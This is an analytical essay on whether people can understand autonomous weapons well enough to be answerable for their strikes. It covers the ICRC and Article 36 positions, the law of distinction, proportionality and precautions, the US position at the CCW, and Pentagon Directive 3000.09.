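# Can people understand autonomous weapons well enough to answer for what they do?

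## What an autonomous weapon does and what there is to understand about it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Existing examples include naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles, munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and, on wider definitions, landmines. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians. Armed forces are now becoming interested in using them against more kinds of target and in busier surroundings, and in using machine learning to recognise targets.

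When an autonomous weapon hits a bus instead of a tank, people expect someone to answer for it. The machine cannot, because law and moral blame apply to persons. But the person who switched it on may not have known that it would strike that bus, or anything on that road. Writers disagree about how much people must understand about an autonomous weapon for someone to remain answerable for its attacks. Some ask that users be able to foresee the weapon's effects, others accept reliability in tests, and others demand access to the reasons behind the system's outputs. Some think no degree of transparency would be enough. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years. In November 2026, they gave their experts another two years and left open whether the eventual rules will be binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

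### From activation to attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, has produced much of the legal work on these weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Many states use substantially the same definition. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a missile that steers itself towards a ship an officer has picked out, or a drone that flies itself while a pilot decides when to fire.

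A person first launches the weapon or switches it on, usually within limits of area, time and type of target. Sensors then measure features of the surroundings such as heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. Software compares these measurements with a target profile, which is the set of readings or features taken to indicate a target. A profile might consist of the infrared signature of a type of tank, or a radar echo with a certain speed and heading. If the match is close enough, the software selects the object, and the weapon fires at it, dives on it or explodes beside it. The software can be very simple. In many air defence systems, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), it only checks whether an incoming object is moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain trajectory, and triggers the weapon if it is.

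A target profile describes a type of thing, so someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a description and an area, and the weapon strikes something there that later fits the description. With a guided missile, the user has already chosen a particular object at a particular place, even if the missile takes ten minutes to get there. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, when or where it will strike, or who will be standing nearby. Better engineering does not remove this ignorance, because even with flawless sensors and a flawless profile, the user could not say which tank the weapon will hit, on which road, or at what time.

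Autonomous weapons do not require machine learning. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons at the time generally ran on simple, rule-based software. For example, a radar-seeking loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Its programmers store the radio-frequency signature of a type of radar and write a rule that if an incoming signal matches the signature, the munition flies towards the source and detonates. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule and work out which signals would satisfy it.

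A learned image recogniser gets its rule from training rather than from a programmer. Developers collect images, label them ("armoured vehicle", "lorry", "bus"), and run a procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs match the labels. The recogniser takes in an image as a set of numbers for each pixel and typically outputs a score for each label. The weapon's makers must then choose the score above which it attacks. A higher threshold means fewer attacks on buses but more missed tanks. The rule is spread across the recogniser's settings, and almost nobody could tell from inspecting them why one image scored high and another low. The rule may also rest on the wrong features. The ICRC gives the example of a recogniser trained on images that show cats only on chairs, which may then miss cats elsewhere or label a chair as a cat. A recogniser whose training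 images showed armour mainly on muddy tracks could presumably go wrong in the same way.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI-powered weapons should be treated separately from conventional autonomous ones because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and obscure who is accountable. If an object recogniser is part of an autonomous weapon, a wrong label can lead to an attack. When the recogniser is used outside such a weapon, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out, nothing happens after it produces a label until a person decides what to do.

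Still, learned rules can be as fixed as written ones. Developers of civilian systems mostly stop training before they put a system to use, and a network whose settings no longer change will generally give the same image the same score every time. But people have no way to predict how it will score an image that nobody has tried. Some systems keep learning after deployment, and these can give the same image different scores at different times.

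### A weapon over farmland

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search an area ten kilometres by ten for armoured vehicles. The munition carries a camera and a learned recogniser, and it will attack the first vehicle that scores above its threshold, without anyone approving the strike. An enemy armoured unit is somewhere in the area, but so are farmers with tractors and combine harvesters, and buses that run between the villages.

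The commander can know a good deal before launch:

- the borders of the search area, and the time after which the munition will shut itself off
- the size of the warhead, and whether anyone can call the munition back
- the type of sensor, and the classes of vehicle that the target profile covers
- how the recogniser performed in tests, on what terrain and in what light, and which objects it confused with armour.

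These facts would hold over any fields on any day. What the commander cannot read off the weapon is what these fields will contain this afternoon. That includes:

- which vehicles come into view, and in what order
- dust, low sun, or a tarpaulin over a harvester, any of which alters the image that reaches the recogniser
- enemy decoys, camouflage and jamming, and interference from other machines
- who is near the vehicle when the munition dives, and whether the crew has climbed out to surrender.

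People can foresee some of the items on the second list in a general way, since it is harvest time, the buses have a timetable, and armies use decoys. Calculation and testing can estimate how often a given recogniser would mistake a harvester for a tank, but they don't show when the buses run.

### Terms for what people can know

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) writes that people commonly want AI to do what they expect, and for intelligible reasons. In other words, they want it to be predictable and understandable. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's findings, notes that how well operators can understand and anticipate a system depends on their own capacities and the environment as well as on the system's design.

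*Predictability* is how well people can say in advance what the weapon will do and with what effects. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense, knowledge of the process by which the system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowledge of the outcome. A landmine can be predictable in the narrow sense but not the broad one. Anyone can learn that it explodes under more than a certain weight, but the soldier who lays it cannot know whether another soldier or a child will step on it. The same is true of the radar-seeking munition, which follows a clear rule with unknown consequences. The munition over farmland is hard to predict in both senses, in the narrow sense because it uses a learned recogniser and in the broad sense because it operates over open countryside.

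*Reliability* is how consistently the weapon performs as intended under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a success rate from summer trials on open steppe is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in a wet autumn among hedgerows. A reliable weapon can also have unpredictable effects. For example, a mine may go off every time someone steps on it, but the people who laid it may not know who that will be.

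*Explainability* is how far someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms that a particular person can understand. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an infantry officer. A system is opaque, or a "black box", when its users, and sometimes its makers too, cannot follow any account of its outputs. Usage of these terms is not settled. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, reports that the technical literature distinguishes slightly between "interpretability" (whether the humans operating a model grasp how it functions and why it produced an output) and "explainability" (a sufficient technical account of how the model reaches its output), and that governments use "transparency" to mean several other things.

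*Traceability* is how far people can track and reconstruct a system's data, design decisions and actions after the event. If the munition stores the camera image, the score, the threshold and the software version, an investigator can establish that it scored a harvester above the threshold. The log may not help the investigator find out why the harvester scored so high, which is a question of explainability.

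*Functional understanding* means knowing what sets a weapon off, what it will then do and where it fails, without knowing its inner workings. The ICRC draws a comparison with laser-guided weapons, whose users need not study optics but must understand that the weapons follow a laser, or they will not realise how a smoke screen affects them. Similarly, users of an autonomous weapon need to know what its sensors measure, how its makers have defined the target profile, and how darkness, weather or deliberate deception affects its performance.

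A weapon can have some of these qualities without the others. A landmine is reliable and easy to explain, but its effects are unforeseeable. A recogniser might have an excellent record over familiar ground even though nobody can explain any of its outputs. The ICRC tends to treat these qualities as one. In its view, using a weapon whose output the user cannot "understand, predict or explain" is tantamount to firing blind. That seems right when the user cannot predict the output, but it is less obvious when the user can predict the output and just cannot explain it. A good part of the disagreement about autonomous weapons starts with this second case.

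### What the law of attack asks for

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its main written rules on attack are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. These rules bind people, and some expressly place duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". With an autonomous weapon, those people have to make their legal judgement before the weapon has found a target.

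The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a bus qualifies by its use for as long as it carries soldiers to the front. The bus looks the same on camera an hour later, when it carries schoolchildren. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which strike military and civilian objects without distinction. In a case much like the farmland one, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian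 vehicles in the area to trigger it. Activating it without knowing what else could trigger it would also be indiscriminate. On this reading, activating the weapon in ignorance violates the rule even if the weapon happens to hit a tank.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, which must be concrete and direct. "Expected" and "anticipated" mean the judgement is made before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. But the commander must weigh harm against advantage, and over farmland knows neither for any particular strike. The tank may stand in an empty field or outside a clinic. After an hour the front may have moved, and destroying the tank may matter much less. The ICRC concludes that users must satisfy themselves that every strike that could occur,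 anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, would be proportionate.

The rule of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives, and choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. "Feasible" means practicable, given the humanitarian and military considerations at the time. For the commander launching a weapon over farmland, this could mean a smaller search area, a launch after the last bus, or a munition with a video link and an abort command. The ICRC holds that if a different weapon would have allowed a human check just before the strike, the rule may require that weapon instead.

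### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that a person is morally responsible for what happens only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. These two conditions go back to Aristotle, who said in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance make an action involuntary.

The control condition requires that the person could have affected whether the thing happened. The commander controls the launch, the borders and the time limit, but it is less clear that the commander controls the munition's encounter with a harvester. Spazian and colleagues observe that the more complex the operations a system performs to carry out an order, the less direct the causal link between the time, context and intent of the order and the effects of the weapon. This counts against the view that control over the launch is control over everything that follows from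 it, as it would be for someone who rolls a boulder down a hill towards a village.

The knowledge condition requires that the person knew what they were doing and what might come of it, or at least should have known. Ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it, so a commander who never asked which vehicles the recogniser confuses with tanks is not excused by not knowing. A fault that no test revealed and no one could specifically have anticipated is a harder case. Spazian and colleagues write that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from such a fault. But everyone involved knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, which might give them a basis for anticipating harm, though not what kind or when. It is far from clear whether such general knowledge is enough for blame.

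### Who needs to understand what

Marijan asks whether a military commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. Presumably not, but somebody on the design team might. The University of York's *Interpretability requirements*, which covers AI systems in general, says that developers mostly need a "global" explanation of the whole model, so that they can predict when it will misbehave, while accident investigators and end users need a "local" explanation of a single output. The advice for end users suits a doctor reading a diagnosis on a screen, but it fits an autonomous weapon badly because the munition may already have struck by the time there is an output to explain. A commander therefore has to rely on functional understanding acquired before launch.

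| Person | When | What this person needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development | How the system behaves across the whole range of inputs, so as to find and correct faults |
| Tester | Before fielding | How often and in what ways it fails, and how closely the test conditions match the places of intended use |
| Legal reviewer | Before adoption, and again after any change in how it selects or engages targets | Whether forces can use it lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances |
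| Commander | Before launch | What could trigger a strike in this area during this period, and what harm to civilians could follow |
| Operator | While the weapon is active | What it is doing now, and whether there is still time to stop it |
| Investigator | After a strike | What it sensed and did, why, and what the people involved could have foreseen |
| Public, including people harmed | Before and after use | What kinds of weapon the state uses and within what limits, and why a particular strike hit whom it hit |

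The legal reviewer's job comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Spazian and colleagues expect reviewers to model how the system could fail and with what effects, and they think existing test methods need a considerable overhaul before anyone can do this well. Armed forces are least willing to explain these weapons to the public. Marijan separates "internal transparency", towards a military's own personnel, from "external transparency", towards other governments and outsiders, and finds militaries much more willing to commit to the internal kind. The advocacy group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, points out that civilian rules on automated data processing already require "explicability" as part of the response to people who suffer harm, and favours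 a similar legal requirement for weapons.

Understanding in one row does not automatically pass to the next. A tester may find that the recogniser mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles when the sun is low, but the finding may sit in an annex that no commander reads. The commander who controls the launch then doesn't know about the error, and the tester who found it has no say in the launch.

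## The view that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects

A commander who cannot say what a weapon is likely to do cannot judge whether the attack will be lawful, and so should not launch it. The ICRC, Article 36 and the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots have all urged governments to adopt this view. Under this view, users need a functional understanding of the weapon, including what it might hit unintentionally.

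### From expected effects to a ban

The law requires a judgement before the attack, but lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon starts. In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because no person makes any assessment after that. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon capable of three strikes has to judge three attacks on targets that nobody has yet picked out.

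A commander who has no idea what could trigger an autonomous weapon's strikes has no basis for judging them. The ICRC (2021) concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or how they are used. It had previously urged limits without specifying whether they should be set by law, policy or shared practice. It now called for binding rules, which would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others. The ICRC also argued that users who could not anticipate what would trigger a strike could not explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person or object, which would make it hard to hold anyone to account for a violation.

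Stop Killer Robots' *A structure to regulate autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) makes a similar point about complex systems built from opaque processes, and adds that such systems may interact too fast for human judgement. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 countries favour a binding instrument, but warns that talks focused on legal compliance may play down the broader importance of human control over force. Anyone who shares that worry will consider foresight necessary but not sufficient.

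The December 2025 paper distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from the misuse of acceptable weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal or expected circumstances of use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC puts weapons that keep learning after activation in this class. It also has doubts about complex swarms, whose collective behaviour people could at best describe with probabilities. More broadly, it says that machine learning makes unpredictable effects likely.

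The case against a weapon that keeps learning is strong, because the weapon may have changed since the commander assessed it. The case is weaker against a target-recognition system whose settings stay fixed, since tests might show fairly well what triggers it even if nobody can explain its scores.

In August 2026 governments were considering a draft text on these weapons from an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged them to keep the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. The ICRC's summary of that ban does not use the word "explained". A separate provision, which the ICRC also wanted to keep, covers explainability along with predictability, reliability and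 traceability. The newer wording arguably fits the view better than the 2021 wording. A commander has to judge a weapon's effects before an attack, and an explanation of the software helps only to the extent that it improves that judgement.

### What a user has to know

Article 36 has given the fullest account of what a user needs to understand. Its *Target profiles* (2019) describes an autonomous weapon as applying force to a "what" instead of a "where and when", so the user has to work out everything in the area that would match the weapon's target profile. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above ten kilograms, so its matches include goats and cars as well as the enemy soldiers its designers had in mind.

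The paper's main example is close to the farmland case. A weapon homes on the heat of vehicle engines, and a commander wants to use it against armour. If testers tried it only on armoured vehicles, they might report that it targets armoured vehicles. That would be true of everything they tried, but relying on it would be disastrous on a road with civilian traffic. The commander does not need to know the sensor values that trigger the weapon, but the testers must have looked for unintended targets that trigger it and passed on what they found.

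Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by Article 36, compare using a weapon with making an online call, which people can do well without knowing how the platform works. They propose that users should be able to describe the external conditions that will make the weapon apply force. For a learned tank recogniser, the user may only be able to say "things that look like tanks", which fails the test because nobody knows in what respect they must look like tanks. *Target profiles* adds that the objects such a recogniser wrongly matches may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice. Moyes (2019), in *An outline for regulation and national-level questions for analysing policy orientations*, accordingly suggested that a ban could cover learned profiles when commanders do not know what actually triggers them.

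Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) turns this view into three duties for users. They must sufficiently understand the weapon, including what would trigger it, and sufficiently evaluate the place where they will use it. They must also limit how long and over what area it operates, so that they can apply the law in a meaningful way. These duties depend on one another. For example, knowing that the weapon's recognition system confuses harvesters with armoured vehicles is little help to a commander who doesn't know that it is harvest time.

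An army can always name an officer who will take the blame, whether or not the officer understood the weapon. Minor and colleagues object that this separates formal accountability from moral responsibility, since only a user who understood the weapon can take responsibility for its effects. They make an exception when a user launches a weapon in good faith and it then fails mechanically, in which case investigators look to the manufacturer instead. This view doesn't reward officers for staying ignorant if launching without the required understanding is itself a violation, as the ICRC holds.

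### Limits in place of knowledge

Even a well-informed user will not know which object the weapon will strike, or when. The ICRC and Article 36 propose limits meant to narrow the range of possible strikes until one person can judge them all in advance. The ICRC says such a judgement is possible only under strict constraints on both the weapon and its surroundings.

The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A tank's status is much less likely to change between activation and strike than that of a requisitioned vehicle, like the bus that carries soldiers and later schoolchildren. Tanks and warships are also easier to distinguish from civilian objects. According to the ICRC, a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one set to target utility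 trucks taken over by soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained this restriction, and in August 2026 the ICRC asked governments to restore it. The restriction would not be sufficient to make a strike lawful, because destroying a tank must still offer a definite military advantage at the time.

Limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates address a different kind of ignorance. A commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date, and it is usually less detailed for a wider area. Article 36 describes a target profile as part of a set of assumptions about how force can be applied, and says users can rely on those assumptions only within a bounded time and space. The delay before the weapon starts searching also matters, because a commander can judge a fifteen-minute search more easily if it starts now than if it starts tomorrow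 afternoon.

Limiting the number of engagements matters because every strike is another chance to hit the wrong target. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes or a fenced military compound. It wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

In the farmland example, the commander's chosen targets pass the first of these tests, since armoured vehicles are military by nature. But the munition attacks whatever its recogniser scores highly, so if harvesters score highly, it will attack them even though the commander's orders restrict it to armour. The commander therefore has to rely mostly on the other limits. The commander could cut the search area down to a strip of woodland where a reconnaissance drone has just filmed the tanks, leaving out the villages and the bus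 route. The munition could be set to shut itself off after searching for fifteen minutes. If tests showed that low sun causes mistakes, the commander could delay the launch until midday. The commander could also send one munition instead of a dozen, with an operator watching the video and ready to abort.

Inside that strip, the commander does not have to know why the recogniser confuses harvesters with tanks, provided there are no harvesters there. Limits on where the weapon is used can therefore replace an explanation of its software, because they change what the weapon will encounter.

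The substitution works only for mistakes that people know about. If the recogniser also gives high scores to some arrangement of straw bales and a parked caravan, but no test has revealed this, the commander has no reason to keep the munition away from caravans. Clearing the area of everything civilian would guard against unknown mistakes as well as known ones, which is probably the best argument for the ICRC's limit on situations. Working farmland at harvest time does not meet that limit, so the commander would have to wait for the farmers to leave or use a weapon for which a person picks the target.

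Article 36 is wary of training the munition to recognise buses and hold its fire. The law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but a list of protected shapes would in effect require civilian objects to match the list. A bus with a tarpaulin over its roof might not match. Commanders might also feel free to use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 therefore wants them to judge the risk to civilians as if the feature did not work.

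Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that a commander can complete the legal assessment before launch, whatever limits are placed on the weapon. The duty to verify a target concerns the particular object under attack. Mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a class, but that does not show that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The weapon's software must therefore do some of the verification after activation. The ICRC has a good answer where only rocket launchers could trigger the weapon, because anything that triggers it then belongs to the lawful class. That answer weakens as the number of lorries in the area rises. Unless the area is cleared of civilian vehicles, a commander who has applied every other limit still relies on the recognition software to tell a tank from a harvester.

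### How much understanding is sufficient?

These proposals depend heavily on the word "sufficiently", but neither the ICRC nor Article 36 quantifies it. The ICRC's most specific statement is that users must be able to predict the effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. If tests showed that the recogniser mistakes one harvester in fifty for a tank, the commander might consider the munition's effects sufficiently predictable while the farmer might not. A government that wants to field the munition could side with the commander without obviously breaking the rule.

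Article 36 replies that states should agree on the rule first and then evaluate each technology against it. Whether a learned profile of a tank passes would depend on how that kind of learning works and how its outputs affect the weapon's operation. Much of the law of attack already works this way. States have never agreed how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds that the British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial, that Norway requires a lawful target to be more likely than not, and that France and Spain demand reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

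This shows that a rule can work without a number, but the lack of one is still somewhat worrying, because "more likely than not" and "reasonable certainty" would permit very different launches. A lax standard is also more serious in a weapons review than in a gunner's decision, because it affects every copy of the weapon instead of a single shot.

Some limits can be exact even if "sufficient" cannot. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target object. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but an inspector can check it by counting. *Target profiles* concedes that caps on the number and scale of strikes are "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" and prefers general principles for the time being, but arbitrary limits can still work, as speed limits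 do.

It would be harder to set the same numerical limits for every weapon, since an hour over open sea is not comparable to an hour over a village. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that any single formula for human control will be too permissive for some uses or too restrictive for others. They propose that a person choose each target by default, with exceptions that states would agree on for particular weapons and settings. Defences against incoming rockets, for instance, might need only a supervisor with a veto. Loitering and learned decision-making would both be reasons for stricter control. The farmland munition loiters and relies on a learned recogniser, so a person would almost certainly have to choose its target or at least approve the strike under this scheme.

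### Would the limits leave anything worth using?

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for things the limits restrict. According to the ICRC, proponents expect them to speed up targeting, close off areas without posting soldiers there, carry on when the enemy jams communications, and let a few people deploy large numbers of weapons. A munition that may search only a small wood, briefly and under supervision, does little of this. The weapon seems most useful where the commander knows least, since artillery might be enough if the commander already knows that the tanks are in the wood.

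In reply, Article 36 points out that anti-missile systems already in service, such as Israel's Iron Dome, would remain lawful under its proposed rules, because operators understand what triggers them, control where and for how long they run, and use them against weapons, not people. The proposals also allow some weapons that operate beyond radio contact. The ICRC asks for supervision as far as is feasible, and otherwise for a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself.

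The Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking loitering munition, is a more telling case. As Sari describes it, a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It attacks only emissions that match its library of hostile air-defence radars, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. The crew knows very well what will trigger a strike, even without knowing where, because the emission that attracts the munition also identifies the radar as part of an air defence. A fairly wide search can therefore be compatible with foresight when the target profile is this narrow, though the crew still needs to know who lives next to the radar.

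The limits would still rule out some useful attacks, including the one over working farmland. The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. In 1996 states tried to make mines acceptable through fencing, monitoring and limits on their active life. In 1997 most of those states decided that these measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, although armies still had uses for them.

How much military usefulness should count depends on the proposal. Existing law permits an attack that is expected to harm some civilians, so long as the harm would not be excessive. A rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether goes further than existing law, and the ICRC accepts that new weapons treaties strike a balance between military utility and humanitarian risk. Governments can reasonably argue about how much military advantage they would lose under such a rule. That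 argument does not work against the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, because a commander who cannot form any expectation of the harm cannot weigh that harm against the military advantage, however valuable the target.

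## The view that tested reliability is enough

A commander can have good grounds for expecting what a weapon will do even if nobody knows why it does it. Suppose testers have shown a target recogniser tens of thousands of vehicles, in every season and on the kind of ground where the army plans to fight, and it has almost never mistaken a harvester for a tank. That record gives the commander reason to expect that it will classify the next harvester correctly, even if no engineer can explain its scores. Supporters of this view think a commander needs to know nothing more about the software. The law makes commanders answerable for harm they should have expected, and a good test record is evidence of what to expect. An army that also required explanations might have to field a less accurate recogniser because it was easier to explain.

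### The American argument against a duty to understand

The United States made the legal part of this argument to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) expert group in Geneva on 2 September 2026. Paragraph 40 of the group's draft, on how well people understand autonomous weapons, called for testing, training, and weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the American delegate objected that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because international humanitarian law contains no such norm.

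The word "abstract" matters because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all concern attacks. An officer who launches a weapon without understanding it may well break one of these rules, but on the American reading the violation would be the attack, not the officer's ignorance. On the ICRC's reading, the ignorance itself makes the attack indiscriminate. The American delegate was willing to keep some of the disputed terms if the text tied them to the rules on attack.

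The United States also proposed its own wording, under which states "should, as appropriate" ensure that people can understand what these weapons can and cannot do in their expected use, and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances. States would do this through testing and evaluation, including simulations, to assess how reliably the weapons identify, select and engage targets. The proposal names only one of the draft's four qualities, reliability. It keeps understanding as an aim, with the words "can be understood", and makes testing the way to achieve it. It does not specify who has to understand the weapon.

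The American argument seems right about the text of the law, but a duty can follow from other duties without appearing in any treaty. Drivers may have no legal duty to understand brakes, but they cannot keep a safe distance without some idea of how long the car takes to stop. Pakistan's delegate had made much the same point just before the American spoke. The draft asks people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it will be lawful, and they can do that only if they can anticipate its behaviour and it behaves consistently.

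Still, a driver needs to know a car's stopping distance and can leave the brake hydraulics to a mechanic. Pakistan's point about the judgement before an attack supports predictability and reliability, and tests can provide evidence of both. Pakistan argued separately that without traceability and explainability, nobody could investigate a strike or establish who was accountable for it. The American wording does not address this, and investigators cannot reconstruct a strike from tests done before the launch.

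### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy requires much more than the United States believes international law requires. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate levels". Most of its detail is about how the department should become confident enough in a weapon to use it.

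AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces the full testing rules, which require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. If the system uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data.

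Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The department must retest changed software to check that its safety features still work, and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. If an army tested the farmland munition on open steppe and then wanted to use it among hedgerows, someone should notice the difference and send it back for testing.

The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and review that training periodically. The aim is for operators and commanders to understand how the weapon's autonomy works and where its limits lie, which is close to functional understanding.

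Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by striking objects such as incoming missiles.

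The farmland munition would need both approvals, because its commander has chosen only a type of target. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive calls for more than tested reliability. One clause says that technologies and data sources should be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". However, an engineer might satisfy this clause by explaining how the department trained and tested a recogniser, without being able to explain why the recogniser gave one harvester a high score.

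The directive also doesn't set a success rate. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. At least on testing, though, its requirements are more concrete than anything in the American proposal in Geneva.

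### Whether the 2023 version still stands

The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In March 2026, a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In late July, the legal website Just Security still described the update as pending.

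No published replacement had been found by early December 2026. The department may have revised the 2023 text without announcing it, so that text may no longer be in force.

A hurried revision would matter a good deal to anyone who relies on testing. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, worried that a new version might compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. If testing became weaker, people who think it is enough would lose almost all the protection they rely on, while people who think commanders must have access to a system's reasons would lose only one safeguard.

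There is also some evidence that developers do not always follow the existing rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials developing AI weapons and other military AI tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, monitoring matters because a test record stays informative only if someone checks that the system and its surroundings still resemble what the testers saw.

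### Medicines, animals and other people

People rely on many things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and researchers still disagree about how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Patients take such drugs because experience and trials have shown that they do more good than harm. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, its leaflet lists the people who should not take it, and doctors report side effects that the trials missed. An army could treat target-recognition software in much the same way, approving it for particular terrain and listing places where it should not be used.

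The comparison with drugs supports the claim that evidence of what something does can justify using it before anyone knows how it works. It is less helpful for deciding how much evidence an army would need. Patients' bodies vary, but patients don't try to defeat the drug, whereas an enemy will study a recogniser in order to defeat it. Patients can also usually refuse a drug, and they take its risks for their own benefit, while the farmer under the munition has agreed to nothing and gains nothing. Both differences are reasons to set a higher standard for weapons and to repeat the tests more often.

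People also rely on trained animals they don't fully understand. A deminer trusts a dog that has passed its tests, although nobody can say exactly which traces in the air the dog responds to. But the dog only signals, and a person then investigates the ground. The dogs that the Soviet army trained in the Second World War to carry explosives under German tanks are a closer parallel to an autonomous weapon. The army had used Soviet tanks in training, and by several accounts some of the dogs ran back under Soviet tanks. They had presumably learned a different target profile from the one their trainers intended.

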